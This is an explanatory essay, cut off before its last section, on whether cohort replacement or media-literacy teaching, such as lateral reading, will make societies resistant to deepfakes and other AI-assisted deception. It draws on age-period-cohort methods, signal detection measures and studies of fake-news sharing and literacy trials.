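# Will generational turnover make societies resilient to AI-generated deception?

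## What resilience means, and how a population can acquire it

Generational turnover is the change a population undergoes as younger people enter it and older people die, even if no individual changes. Social scientists also call it cohort replacement, where a cohort is all the people born in the same span of years. It suggests a hopeful forecast about online deception: people who grew up with the internet should be harder to fool than people who first used it late in life, so a society should become harder to fool as the internet generations replace older ones. The forecast matters more now that AI systems can produce convincing synthetic media, meaning images, audio or video that AI has generated or altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that imitates a real or realistic person. Chatbots add another means of deception because they can argue a case with one person at a time, at very low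 cost.

Two other views compete with the forecast. One is that people resist deception only if somebody teaches them how, whenever they were born. The other is that no amount of individual skill will be enough, and protection has to come from tools, institutions and rules. All three are claims about where resilience comes from, so the term needs a careful definition.

### Resilience belongs to a society

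Researchers studying disasters, infrastructure and economic development used the term "resilience" before AI researchers did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes a resilient society as one that can resist a shock, absorb it while it lasts, recover afterwards, and adapt so that the next one does less damage. It also gives examples for synthetic media. Media literacy (the knowledge and habits people use to find, judge and pass on information) and labels that disclose synthetic content help a society resist. Detection software that flags fakes as they appear helps it absorb an attack while platforms keep running. Correction notices help it recover, and laws that make people liable for unauthorised or undisclosed fakes help it adapt. Media literacy is the only one of these measures that consists of individuals' own knowledge and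 habits.

In *Resilience to Online Disinformation*, Humprecht, Esser and Van Aelst (2020) treat resilience as a collective characteristic of countries. In a resilient country, disinformation does not reach many people. Those who do meet it are less inclined to support or share it, and some can counter it. The conditions they expect to weaken a country's resilience include political polarisation, populist communication, low trust in the news, weak public broadcasters and audiences scattered over many small outlets. None of these conditions is a skill, so two countries whose citizens are equally good at spotting fakes could still differ a good deal in resilience. *Disinformation Resilience in Backsliding Democracies* applies the framework to countries whose elites are dismantling democratic institutions.

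*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) offers a finer division for measuring how ready a country is for the risks of advanced AI. It separates vulnerability (background conditions that predispose a society to harm) from coping capacity (the means to respond in the immediate aftermath) and adaptive capacity (policies that reshape the situation over the longer term). The paper applies these categories to cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, but they fit deception too. A more skilled generation would lower a country's vulnerability but do little for its coping capacity, such as an election office's ability to correct a forged announcement within the hour.

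For deception, then, resilience is a society's capacity to keep its beliefs and decisions sound while others try to deceive it.

### Judging, sharing, being persuaded, losing something

Suppose that two days before an election, a fabricated video shows a local official announcing that a polling station has moved. Ruth believes it but sends it to nobody. Her neighbour Paul recognises it as fake but forwards it to forty people as a joke, and some of them believe it. Paul judged the video better than Ruth did, but only he spread it. Ruth may go to the wrong address and lose her vote, or she may see a correction on the evening news in time to go to the right one.

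Persuasion differs from all of these because there may be nothing false to spot. A chatbot might use only accurate statements in a ten-minute conversation that convinces Paul voting is pointless. Skill at judging headlines would not obviously help him.

Researchers distinguish between these outcomes. Experiments of the kind that *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* reviews randomly assign participants either to rate the accuracy of a series of posts or to say whether they would share them, because people can answer the two questions on different grounds. Altay, Berriche and Acerbi, in *Misinformation on Misinformation*, warn against using the number of clicks and shares as a measure of belief, and they treat the influence of misinformation on behaviour as a separate question. An age gap in one outcome is therefore weak evidence of an age gap in another.

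*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a causal chain from the use of an AI system, through an initial harm, to a wider impact. In its election example, someone uses AI to make synthetic media, voters form false beliefs, and the result is disenfranchisement, misrepresentation or political instability. A society can intervene before each of these three stages. It can criminalise election interference (avoidance), run awareness campaigns and detection tools (defence), or investigate afterwards and in an extreme case rerun the vote (remedy). Voters' better judgement helps only at the defence stage, between the forgery and the belief.

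### Discernment and response bias

Most of the evidence on age concerns judging, where a simple score can mislead badly. On a test with ten true headlines and ten false ones, a reader who calls all 20 false catches every fake but also rejects every true headline. This reader has a strong response bias (a general leaning towards one answer whatever the item) but shows no discernment, which is the ability to tell true items from false ones, or real media from AI-made media.

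Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, separate the two with tools that psychologists first developed for studies of perception. Two proportions are enough. H is the share of true headlines that a reader calls true, and FA (for "false alarm") is the share of false headlines that the reader calls true. The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the midpoint of a bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.2) is about −0.84. Then:

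- discernment: d′ = z(H) − z(FA)
- response bias: c = −[z(H) + z(FA)] / 2

A reader with a d′ of zero cannot tell the two kinds apart. A reader with a positive c leans towards answering "false", and one with a negative c leans towards "true". Here are four imaginary readers of the 20 headlines.

| Reader | True headlines called true | False headlines called true | Fakes caught | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
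| Rejects everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 | 0 | 1.64 |
| Accepts everything | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0 | −1.64 |
| Balanced | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 8 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Wary | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9 | 1.53 | 0.51 |

(z has no finite value at exactly 0 or 1, so the first two rows use a standard correction that replaces 0 with 0.05 and 1 with 0.95 when there are ten items of a kind.)

The wary reader catches more fakes than the balanced one but discerns slightly less well, because she catches one extra fake and wrongly rejects two more true stories. Ranking the four readers only by the fakes they catch would nearly reverse the correct order.

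In many studies, participants rate the accuracy of news on a scale instead of answering yes or no. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Pfänder and Altay define discernment as the average rating of true news minus the average rating of false news. They define bias as the error on true news minus the error on false news, where each error is the distance from the correct end of the scale. If a reader rates true items at 0.7 and false items at 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 is fully accurate, discernment is 0.3. The errors are 0.3 on true news and 0.4 on false news, so bias is −0.1, a slight leaning towards credulity.

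The two quantities call for different remedies, as Pfänder and Altay point out. Gullible people need more scepticism, whereas people who already doubt too much need more reason to trust reliable sources. A campaign that urges everyone to beware of fakes would make the second group doubt even more. If people can tell true from false but accept falsehoods anyway, the problem is motivation or attention, which will be hard to improve through lessons. A young cohort might catch more deepfakes than its grandparents simply because it suspects every video. That would be a poor kind of resilience, because a society of such people would also ignore genuine recordings of wrongdoing.

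### Three routes to a more resilient population

A population can become more resilient because its members are replaced, because they learn, or because their surroundings start to demand less of them.

Replacement is the least intuitive of these, since it needs no one to change. *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* (Fosse and Winship, 2019) traces the idea to the sociologist Karl Mannheim and the demographer Norman Ryder. Mannheim held that each cohort takes on values and beliefs that it carries until death. Ryder saw that births and deaths alone can therefore transform a society, even if no individual changes their opinions. For example, if a third of the people who die in some decade knew how to check a source, and two thirds of those who come of age know how, the skill becomes more common even if nobody learns it as an adult.

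Learning means that living people become more resilient, whether through a course, a campaign, or the experience of having been fooled. Vaisey (2023), in *Cohorts and Cultural Change*, contrasts this with replacement as a model of how cultures change. In the learning model, individuals actively update in response to the times, whereas in the replacement model, dispositions settle early and culture changes as new generations replace old ones. Both can happen at once. Pew Research Center describes public support for same-sex marriage as growing both because more supportive generations replaced less supportive ones and because every generation, including the oldest, became more supportive. Demographers can split an observed change into the parts due to turnover and to individual change.

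Changing people's surroundings can protect them without making them any different. A bank that delays large transfers protects a customer who believes the cloned voice on the phone. Platforms can also label synthetic video, and laws can penalize impersonation.

Road safety shows how the routes combine. Pedestrian deaths in Britain rose with the motor car and later fell. Bernardi and colleagues attribute the fall partly to speed limits and safety campaigns, not only to greater caution among pedestrians. They define resilience as the capacity to adapt in this way, and they observe that some adaptation happens spontaneously but that it usually benefits from planning and effort. Someone who expects generational turnover to make a society resilient is in effect relying on spontaneous adaptation.

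### Age, period and cohort effects

Generational turnover can help only if the differences between young and old are of a particular type. Researchers distinguish three types, and Pew Research Center gives a familiar example of each.

An age effect is a difference that comes from how old people are, so each cohort shows it when it reaches that age. Young Americans vote less than their elders, for example, but the Baby Boomers also voted little when they were young and now vote at high rates. A period effect is a change that affects people of all ages at about the same time, as when the attacks of 11 September 2001 made terrorism a higher priority for the public. A cohort effect is a lasting difference that comes from when people were born and grew up. Americans who came of age in the Great Depression leaned towards the Democratic Party for decades afterwards.

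Any of the three effects could produce a gap in resistance to deception. Older people might do worse because memory and attention decline, which would be an age effect, or because they learned to judge information from newspapers and three television channels, which would be a cohort effect. Cheap voice cloning, which confronts everybody at once, would produce a period effect. Turnover can change a population's resistance only through cohort effects. If the gap is an age effect, today's young adults will become more vulnerable as they age, and the young adults who replace them will be no more resistant than they were.

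A natural thought is to test young and old people and see. The obstacle is arithmetic:

birth year = survey year − age

In a single survey, everyone answers in the same year, so a person's age determines their birth year. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the effects of generation using age-period-cohort analysis* gives the example of a respondent aged 50 in 2016, who must have been born around 1966. Comparing old people with young people therefore also means comparing people born earlier with people born later, and no statistical adjustment can separate the effects of age and birth year.

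An invented example shows why it matters whether a gap between young and old comes from age or from birth cohort. Suppose that on a test in 2026, 25-year-olds average 80 points and 70-year-olds average 62, with scores falling steadily by 0.4 points per year of age. Let α be the effect of being one year older and γ the effect of being born one year later. Within one survey, being a year older also means being born a year earlier, so, as Fosse and Winship note, the observed slope is α − γ. A slope of −0.4 fits a pure age effect (α = −0.4, γ = 0), a pure cohort effect (α = 0, γ = 0.4) and an even split (α = −0.2, γ = 0.2) equally well. If nothing else changes, the 25-year-olds will reach 70 in 2071. Under the pure age effect they will then score 62, the same as the 70-year-olds of 2026, so 45 years of turnover will not have raised the scores of 70-year-olds. They will score 80 under the pure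 cohort effect and 71 under the even split.

Following the same people over time does not isolate the effect of age either. A researcher who tests a group in 2016 and again in 2026 measures the effect of ten more years of age mixed with the effects of everything that happened in those years, including the spread of generative AI. In Fosse and Winship's notation, the yearly change is α + π, where α is the age effect and π is the period effect.

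Surveys repeated over decades are the best available data, because they let researchers compare 25-year-olds in 1980, 2000 and 2020. Pew Research Center suggests that at least 50 years of data is ideal. Even then, researchers face the identification problem, which Vaisey describes as having three effects to estimate (age, cohort and period) and only two "real" variables to estimate them with. Age plus birth year minus survey year is always zero, so researchers can add any number to the age and cohort slopes, subtract it from the period slope, and fit the data equally well. They can recover bends and sudden jumps in the trends from the data alone, but to divide the straight-line part among the three effects they need an outside assumption, such as that one effect is zero or can only run in one direction.

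Because of this problem, Pew Research Center now does generational analysis only when it has historical data on earlier generations at a similar stage of life. There can be no such data yet for deepfakes and persuasive chatbots, which did not exist when older generations were young.

### What depends on the answer

A society may become better at withstanding AI-generated deception as people raised on the internet replace people who were not, or it may have to teach the skill or build protection around people who lack it. If turnover will make society resilient soon enough, waiting is a reasonable policy. Courses take money and school hours, and rules on synthetic media can get in the way of satire and ordinary editing. It is also uncertain how much such measures would help, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures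 work against AI-related harms.

If generational turnover will not make societies resilient, waiting for it does harm. Fraud and manipulation continue, schools put off lessons that pupils needed, and the young adults whose skill at spotting deception justified the delay may lose that skill as they age. Companies and agencies are still strongly tempted to wait. The benefits of resilience are spread thinly over everyone, so each has a reason to leave the expense to others, and the belief that time will solve the problem is another.

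## The case that generational turnover will bring resilience

The best evidence for relying on generational turnover comes from Facebook. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, Americans over 65 shared articles from fake news sites several times as often as Americans under 30, even after researchers controlled for politics and education. If the young did better because they grew up online, they should still do better when they are old, and the problem should shrink as they replace older generations, even without new courses or laws.

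### Who shared fake news in 2016

In *Less than you think*, Guess, Nagler and Tucker (2019) looked at what people had posted on Facebook instead of asking them to remember it. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 3,500 Americans in spring 2016 and went back to them twice before the vote. After the election, it asked for temporary access to their Facebook profiles, which let the researchers match the posts of 1,191 people to their survey answers. The researchers counted links to 21 websites that BuzzFeed News journalists had identified as publishers of invented election stories.

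Only 8.5% of people had posted even one link to these sites. The Washington Post's *Who Was Most Likely to Share Fake News in 2016?* (2019) breaks that figure down by age. Among people over 65, 11.3% had shared at least one such link, compared with 3% of those aged 18 to 29. The over-65s also shared more articles each, 0.75 on average, compared with 0.26 in the next-oldest group.

The age gap might have reflected politics, since most fake news in 2016 favoured Donald Trump, or other differences between older and younger Americans. To check, the researchers used a statistical model to hold constant each person's ideology, education, income, sex, race and total number of links posted. People over 65 still shared about 6.7 times as many fake articles as comparable people under 30. The gap remained when the researchers controlled for party, and no other demographic trait predicted sharing consistently.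 Age did not predict who shared ordinary hard news, so the gap was not just a result of older people posting more about current affairs.

"Nearly seven times" is a rough figure, however, because it rests on the 101 people who shared any fake article, only 13 of whom shared five or more. The paper's standard error (0.75) implies a 95% range from about 1.5 times to 29 times. When the researchers used a second list, built from stories that fact-checkers had debunked, the gap was between three and four times and the range was much narrower. A careful supporter of turnover should rely on this smaller figure, which is still large.

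The study leaves other explanations open. The researchers could not see anyone's News Feed, so they could not rule out that older users had seen more fake articles than younger ones. They also could not tell whether people believed what they posted. More than half of the Facebook users in the survey either declined to share their data or could not be matched.

### Late arrival or ageing memory

Guess and colleagues suggested two reasons why older people might share more fake news. First, people who were already in their sixties in 2016 may never have acquired the digital media literacy to judge news online, and they may compound the problem by treating a friend's endorsement as a sign that a story is credible. Second, as memory weakens with age, people find it harder to recall where they heard a claim, and a false claim they have met before can start to feel true. If memory is the cause,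 the researchers expect the damage to grow as misinformation becomes more common and the information environment more complex, changes that generative AI contributes to.

In its summary of the study, the NYU Center for Data Science described late arrival as a cohort effect, which younger people would probably not repeat, and memory decline as an age effect, which they might. Turnover will help only to the extent that late arrival explains the gap. If it explains all of it, the young adults of 2016 will keep their habits, and about 3% of them will share fake news in a similar campaign once they are all past 65, in the 2060s. If memory decline explains it instead, the figure will be about 11%, the same as for people over 65 in 2016.

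In The Washington Post, the researchers wrote that they could not distinguish the effects of age from those of birth cohort, and that they did not know whether people raised in the digital environment would share more fake news as they aged.

One finding supports the late-arrival explanation. The people who posted the most links of all kinds were, if anything, less likely to post links to fake articles, as one would expect if people learn to recognise bad sites through practice. But the support is weak because, in the full statistical model, the number of fake articles people posted rises slightly with the total number of links they posted.

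### How younger people check what they see

If growing up online leaves people better equipped to handle deception, they should also respond differently to doubtful information. *Generational Differences in Digital Resilience in Four Countries* (Boulianne, 2026) reports a survey of about 6,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Canada in February 2021, at the height of the pandemic. About half of respondents under 35 had visited a fact-checking organisation's site or social media page in the previous year, compared with fewer than one in five of those aged 55 and over.

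Among respondents who had recently seen misinformation on social media, 63% of those aged 18 to 24 said they had compared it with other sources, against 43% in the two oldest groups. About a third of the under-35s had reported misinformation to the platform, compared with 6% of the over-65s. These differences mostly held when Boulianne controlled for education, income, political interest and ideology, but in the UK and France the age differences in comparing sources were not statistically significant.

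This is encouraging for the turnover argument, since a more resilient cohort should have these habits. But the survey records what people said they did, and young adults who have had lessons on fact-checking may know which answer sounds good. Respondents also decided for themselves what counts as misinformation, so someone who mistakenly reports a true story looks as resilient as someone who catches a hoax. And the British media regulator Ofcom, whose surveys Boulianne cites, has found that young people are less likely than older people to report harmful content.

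Boulianne interprets the results as generational, partly because the two youngest groups behaved alike. But the odds of all three habits fall with each older age group, and a gradual effect of ageing would produce the same pattern.

It is also unclear what gave young people these habits. Boulianne points to digital literacy lessons at school and to heavier use of social media, which gives young people more misinformation to react to. As a rough test of the lessons' effect, Boulianne compared current students with other people. In general, students did no more checking, and Canadian students were less likely to use fact-checking sites. The test is weak because people in their late twenties may have had the same lessons years before. The cause matters because, if lessons produced the gap, each new cohort will be better at checking only while schools keep teaching it, which is closer to the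 rival view that resilience has to be taught.

*Practicing Information Sensibility* (Hassoun, Beacock and colleagues, 2023) examined what checking information looks like in practice, which a survey cannot show. In spring 2022, the researchers studied 35 Americans aged 13 to 24, all from Generation Z (born between 1997 and 2012). They interviewed participants in pairs, watched them search on a shared screen, had them keep a diary for a week and then interviewed each one alone.

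The participants mostly came across information in their feeds instead of searching for it, and they checked it against other people's reactions. One teenager described reading the comments to see whether people confirmed or corrected a post, then searching Google, then looking at what other creators said. The researchers regard this as a form of lateral reading, which means checking a source by leaving the page to see what others say about it. Two other participants looked into a lurid rumour about the singer Katy Perry and found nothing conclusive from major news outlets. They then went to TikTok and decided that the story must be false because her fans were not talking about it. This method is quick and has some merit, since fans who follow a singer every day probably would have noticed.

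The same method can also go badly wrong. Some participants believed a video more if it had more likes, and few considered whether the commenters were real people. This is awkward for the turnover argument, because Guess and colleagues listed reliance on social endorsement as a possible weakness of *older* users. Comments and likes are useful evidence only while they come mostly from people with honest opinions, and AI has made it easy to write thousands of comments that appear to come from such people.

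Hassoun and colleagues found one habit that seemed protective. They call it "good enough" reasoning, which means stopping a search without a firm answer. One young woman, torn between relatives who disagreed about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, concluded that she couldn't be sure and stopped looking for an answer. Misinformation often appeals by offering certainty, so being comfortable with uncertainty may help people resist it.

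The researchers also guessed which habits are specific to the cohort. They attributed Generation Z's trust in first-hand accounts over expertise, and in part its reliance on comments, to its upbringing. They classed "good enough" reasoning as a period effect, a response to information overload that people of any age might share. If they are right, turnover will spread the habits that they warn can make people easier to mislead, but will do little to spread "good enough" reasoning, which they think protects people. These are only hypotheses from a small sample with no older people for comparison. Nearly half of the participants were users of fringe media, whom the researchers had deliberately recruited.

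### Where the "digital native" comes from

The belief that growing up online has lasting effects is older than the worry about fake news. Marc Prensky, an American writer and designer of educational games, gave it its best-known form in *Digital Natives, Digital Immigrants* (2001), which compared digital technology to a language. He described a cohort effect, in which young people speak the language natively, while older people can learn it but always keep an "accent", such as printing out an email to read it or phoning to ask whether it arrived.

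His claims, however, were about how young people learn. He thought that they preferred speed, pictures, games and doing several things at once. He did not claim that they were better at telling true from false, and he conceded that reflection, which he linked to critical thinking, appeared to have suffered. He also thought that schools should change how they taught digital natives, and he presented the alternative of leaving them to educate themselves when they grew up as absurd.

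The evidence behind the essay was loose. For example, Prensky based his estimate that the average graduate had read for under 5,000 hours in their life on the book list of one unusually keen reader, and he describes such figures in his notes as order-of-magnitude approximations. He also relied heavily on research showing that experience reshapes the brain, but by his own account that research found that the brain can change throughout life. This makes a permanent divide between natives and immigrants harder to defend, because an older person could in principle learn a native's skills with enough practice.

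Bennett, Maton and Kervin (2008) made the main scholarly objection in *The 'digital natives' debate*, a review that found little evidence for the idea. In a survey of 4,374 American students at 13 institutions, nearly all used email and word processors, but only about 21% created their own content for the web, and many had weaker skills than the label implied. They suggested that there may be as much variation within the generation as between generations. They also doubted that everyday skills carry over, arguing that knowing how to find cheats for a computer game need have nothing to do with judging whether a website is useful for a school project. Researchers who watched pupils search the web had seen them choose hastily, with little evaluation. Bennett, Maton and Kervin likened the debate to a "moral panic", in which dramatic language gives a claim more prominence than its evidence deserves.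 Bennett and Maton (2010) repeated in *Beyond the 'digital natives' debate* that the idea had spread through claims rather than evidence.

Variation within a generation does not refute the forecast about turnover, because a population can improve through replacement as long as the younger cohort is better on average, even if many of its members are easily deceived. Some of the reviewers' figures are also out of date. In one of their Australian studies, only 24% of students used social networks. The doubt about whether skills carry over is a much more serious objection, because the forecast assumes that people who are at ease with a technology are also good at judging the content they see through it. On at least one test of headlines, according to Copenhagen Business School, Generation Z did worst.

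Prensky himself, in *H. Sapiens Digital* (2009), proposed moving on from natives and immigrants to "digital wisdom". The original pair of terms stuck anyway.

### Children who grow up with AI

Since ChatGPT appeared, several writers have made the same argument about younger children. In *Evolution Before Our Eyes*, published a few weeks before he died, Prensky (2025) argued that technology is not breaking today's children and that a new kind of human is emerging, with new capabilities. He was unable to record this last message himself, so his website presents it as a video in an AI clone of his voice and labels the voice as cloned. In an earlier post, which the education writer Stephen Downes quotes, Prensky predicted that young people would steer generative AI as naturally as they move their own limbs.

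OODA Loop's *The Rise of the AI Natives Shaping the Future* dates the first "AI natives" to births in about 2017 or 2018. It predicts that they will differ from older people even more than digital natives did, because they will create things with AI and converse with it, whereas digital natives mainly consumed digital media. Like Prensky's first essay, these forecasts are about fluency, and someone who is very good at getting an AI system to write a story can still believe a false answer from it.

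Other writers doubt that fluency will protect anyone. In *Generative AI in the classroom*, the education lecturer Sam Lovatt questions whether pupils can use AI well just because they grew up with screens. Scientific American warns that children may be particularly trusting of chatbots because the answers sound natural and confident. The Nation (2026) links AI-made videos to overconfidence among digital natives, and argues that the average viewer can rarely tell which videos are real without professional expertise. Even MediaPost's *The AI Native Generation Is Upon Us*, which is fairly hopeful about these children, says they "must be forced to be cynical", implying that someone has to teach them.

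Children may become cynical without being pushed to. In *What ‘AI slop’ is really doing to distrusting Gen Alpha kids*, Jonathan Margolis describes showing his six-year-old grandson old footage of Nottingham Forest winning the European Cup. The boy said "fake" and turned away, though Margolis remembered watching the match live. Margolis admired this at first, then found it chilling. One anecdote proves little, but a blanket "fake" like this reflects response bias rather than discernment. Margolis still has some hope that these children will rebel against their elders' fixation on screens and rely more on family and friends.

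The idea of an AI native also creates a problem for the original forecast. If people are at home only with the technology of their childhood, then adults who grew up with websites and social media are newcomers to cloned voices and persuasive chatbots. By OODA Loop's dates, nobody in Boulianne's survey or the Generation Z interviews is an AI native. Their habits will protect them from AI-generated deception only if skills learned on one technology carry over to the next.

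## The case that resilience has to be taught

The main rival to relying on generational turnover is the view that judging information is a skill that has to be learned. On this view, growing up online does not supply the skill, but people of any age can acquire it. If so, waiting for the next generation will gain a society little, while teaching could bring improvement within months. Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025), in *Judging a text by its author*, write that good strategies for identifying credible sources "do not come naturally" at any age, even to many highly educated people. This fits the weak link between years of schooling and discernment.

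### What young people do without lessons

Between June 2018 and May 2019, Breakstone, Smith and colleagues gave 3,446 American high-school students six tasks to complete with a live internet connection. The students struggled with all six (*Students' Civic Online Reasoning*, 2019). Two thirds could not tell news stories from advertisements on a popular website's homepage. Over half thought an anonymous Facebook video, shot in Russia, was strong evidence of voter fraud in the United States. When asked to investigate a website about climate science, 96% did not discover its ties to the fossil fuel industry.

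These students came from 16 school districts in 14 states and, according to the News Literacy Project, an American non-profit, matched the demographic profile of the country's high-school students. They had grown up with the web and could have looked up the answers in another tab. The study shows that young people judge sources badly, but it included no older adults, so it can't show whether they do better or worse than their grandparents.

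Several studies have tested whether children recognize a hoax website about an endangered octopus that lives in trees. Loos and Ivan report in *Using Media Literacy to Fight Digital Fake News in Later Life* that 6 of 53 American 13-year-olds identified the hoax in an early study. Ten years later, only 2 of 27 Dutch children aged 11 and 12 did. In Brazil, none of 40 pupils did. These results show no improvement after ten more years of the internet, but the samples are tiny and the children differed in age and country. The Dutch pupils' teacher had also endorsed the site, which may have made them less suspicious.

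### Lateral reading, step by step

The best-known lessons teach lateral reading. The climate site from the American test, co2science.org, shows how it works.

Most students read a page vertically, from top to bottom. On this one they would find a promise to "disseminate factual reports" and a web address ending in .org, which many people take as a sign of respectability. All of this evidence comes from the people whose reliability is in question. A lateral reader does something else:

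1. She notes the name of the site or the organisation behind it and puts off reading the rest.
2. She opens a new tab and searches for that name, because a search for the topic would mostly bring up more pages about carbon dioxide.
3. She looks down the list of results before clicking, and picks sources that have no stake in the matter, such as an encyclopaedia entry or a newspaper report.
4. She finds out who runs the site and who pays for it, and so learns of its ties to the fossil fuel industry.
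5. She decides whether the page deserves her time. She might go elsewhere for climate science, or return and read the page as one side's case.

The method comes from professional fact-checkers. According to Fendt and colleagues, Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched fact-checkers at work and found that they almost completely disregarded a page's content while they investigated who had published it. AASA's *Media Literacy Takes on the Digital Morass* describes them as evaluating a site "first, by leaving it". The fact-checkers reached better verdicts than vertical readers, and in less time.

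Lateral reading has an advantage against AI-generated deception because it does not depend on finding flaws in the item itself. People trained to spot AI-made faces look harder at the picture, which helps less as the pictures improve. But a lateral reader needs a name to look up, which an anonymous video or a private conversation with a chatbot may not provide, and she needs the rest of the web to be mostly honest. The teenagers who checked rumours in the comments under a post were also looking beyond the post itself, but they relied on people whose identity and motives they did not know.

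### What happened when schools taught it

Wineburg, Breakstone and other members of the Stanford group then tested whether ordinary teachers could teach the method. For *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2021), they trained high-school teachers in one urban district, who then gave six one-hour lessons over three months in a compulsory government course. The researchers compared these classes with matched classes that had the usual lessons. According to the Digital Inquiry Group's summary, students who had the lessons improved significantly in judging the credibility of online content. The Stanford group's *Lateral reading* (2021) reports similar success with college students in an online course that had no live classes.

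*Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial in Bihar, India's poorest state. The researchers recruited 13,592 pupils aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages and randomly chose about half the villages to receive a course on misinformation, with four 90-minute sessions over about 14 weeks and homework in between. Pupils in the other villages took a conversational English course with the same number of sessions, so that both groups would put in a similar effort. The researchers worked with a state government agency to offer both as official courses that led to a certificate.

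The lessons covered health rumours. They explained what misinformation is and how people's biases contribute to it, and taught pupils to consider a message's emotional tone and ask which authority is competent on a topic. In the last session, pupils acted out a family dinner where a child responds to a parent who has shared a false claim.

A few weeks after the course, the researchers asked pupils to rate the accuracy of eight health stories, half of them true. Teachers had discussed only two of the eight in class. Pupils in the villages with the course scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on discernment than the others (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average). They also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on deciding what to share, and the same on deciding which sources to trust. The researchers calculate that the course moved the median pupil from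 the 50th to the 61st percentile. These are averages over everyone assigned to the course, but only about half of all pupils attended every session, so the effect on those who attended was larger.

The trial also weakens the idea that resilience depends on a digital childhood. Only 11.5% of the pupils owned a mobile phone and 19% reported using the internet, yet they improved after about six hours of teaching.

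Several features of the trial make its success harder to copy. The families had volunteered. The researchers hired and trained their own teachers because absenteeism is common in Bihar's public schools, and they used different teachers for the English course, so part of the effect may be due to the teachers. The course also combined facts, skills and social pressure, and nobody can yet say which part worked. Amar and colleagues caution against assuming that the same lessons would work as well in an ordinary public school in India.

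### How large the effect is across trials

Fendt and colleagues combined 64 controlled studies, with 17,120 participants, of lessons in judging the credibility of sources. On average, people who had lessons did 0.42 standard deviations better than people who didn't, or 0.36 after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. The corrected effect puts the average person who had lessons ahead of about 64% of those who had none. Lateral reading did best of the four approaches compared, with an effect of 0.55. Another meta-analysis, *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation*, covered 49 experiments and 81,155 people and also found that lessons generally help.

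Two details make the average less impressive. The effect on people's ability to judge which sources were credible, the outcome that matters most here, was only 0.29, compared with about 0.5 for how they searched and what they knew about sources. Results also varied so widely across studies that, by the meta-analysis's estimate, a new study of the same kind could find anything from a modest harm (−0.33) to a very large benefit (1.17).

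Researchers disagree about whether longer teaching works better. Amar and colleagues think it does, pointing out that earlier trials in poorer countries mostly consisted of one short session and mostly failed. In one of these, Badrinathan's *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, 1,224 Indians took part around the 2019 election and some of them received an hour of in-person training. Democratic Erosion's evidence brief *How Effective Are Media Literacy Interventions at Countering Misinformation* (2024), which predates the publication of the Bihar results, concludes that intensive programmes are not necessarily better than light ones. The results from Fendt and colleagues fall in between, with effects of 0.46 for courses of several sessions, 0.38 for single sessions and 0.37 for materials that people only read or watched. Longer teaching probably helps a little in general, and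 perhaps much more where people have little schooling and little access to the internet.

### Better judgement or only more suspicion

A lesson about fake news could make people doubt everything, and some of this happened in Bihar. Just after the course, pupils believed false stories much less, but also believed true stories slightly less. Amar and colleagues consider this a reasonable trade-off in a country where well-known news channels passed off video-game footage as combat during the 2025 conflict with Pakistan.

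Altay and Pfänder, in *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?*, object that the usual measure, the gap between ratings of true and false news, mixes discernment with response bias. Suppose pupils call 97% of true stories and 58% of false ones true, and a lesson makes them a little more doubtful about everything but no better at telling the two apart. Belief in true stories might then fall to 93% and belief in false ones to 42%. The gap would grow from 39 points to 51, but d′, which measures discernment separately from response bias, would stay at 1.68. Pupils in Bihar also trusted nearly everything at first, so suspicion alone could in principle have produced much of their gain.

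The follow-up results suggest that the course did more than make pupils suspicious. In the invented example, belief in false stories falls by about 0.32 standard deviations and belief in true ones by about 0.23. Amar and colleagues surveyed 2,059 of the pupils again about four months after the course. Those who had taken it were still better at rejecting false stories, by 0.33 standard deviations for health and 0.31 for politics. Their belief in true stories was lower by only 0.06 and 0.01, differences too small to distinguish from zero. Suspicion alone would have lowered belief in true stories more, so most of the lasting gain looks like discernment.

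Lateral reading sends people to a search engine, which carries a different risk. Bouleimen, Luceri and colleagues (2023), in *Online search is more likely to lead youth to validate true news*, asked students in Italy and Switzerland how likely each of six headlines was to be accurate, invited them to check online and then asked again. The true headlines included a strange story about jailers who tormented prisoners with the song "Baby Shark", and one of the false ones recommended coconut oil against COVID-19.

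Students judged only 19% of the true headlines correctly before searching, but 88% after. Their accuracy on false headlines fell from 96% to 80%, though this drop may have been due to chance. The researchers conclude that searching is better at confirming true news than at exposing false news.

The results look more favourable on signal detection measures. Before searching, students called 19% of true headlines and 4% of false ones true, which gives a d′ of about 0.9 and a strong leaning towards "false" (c of about 1.3). After searching, they called 88% of true headlines and 20% of false ones true, which gives a d′ of about 2.0 and a slight leaning towards "true" (c of about −0.2). These pooled figures are rough because they rest on six headlines, and the study had no control group. Still, searching seems to have more than doubled the students' ability to tell true headlines from false ones.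 It also seems to have removed a tendency to disbelieve headlines, which had made the students look good at catching fakes.

One search in five ended with a student accepting a false story, which remains a concern. The largest drop was for the claim about coconut oil, a subject on which the web was full of bad information. AI makes it easy to fill search results with pages that support a false claim, and Bouleimen and colleagues had not taught their students how to choose among results, the third step of lateral reading.

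On average, only 39% of the students who answered the questions about a headline searched to check it when invited to. People can know how to check and still not bother, and Democratic Erosion's brief reports that some studies find lessons more effective when they also give people a reason to use their skills, for example by appealing to social norms. In Bihar, the lessons did not change pupils' behaviour overall, including their willingness to volunteer as "truth ambassadors" who dispel rumours for the local government. Boys became more willing to act against misinformation but girls did not, even though both had improved equally at telling true from false. Amar and colleagues attribute this difference to norms that discourage girls from confronting people in public.

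### How long the lessons last

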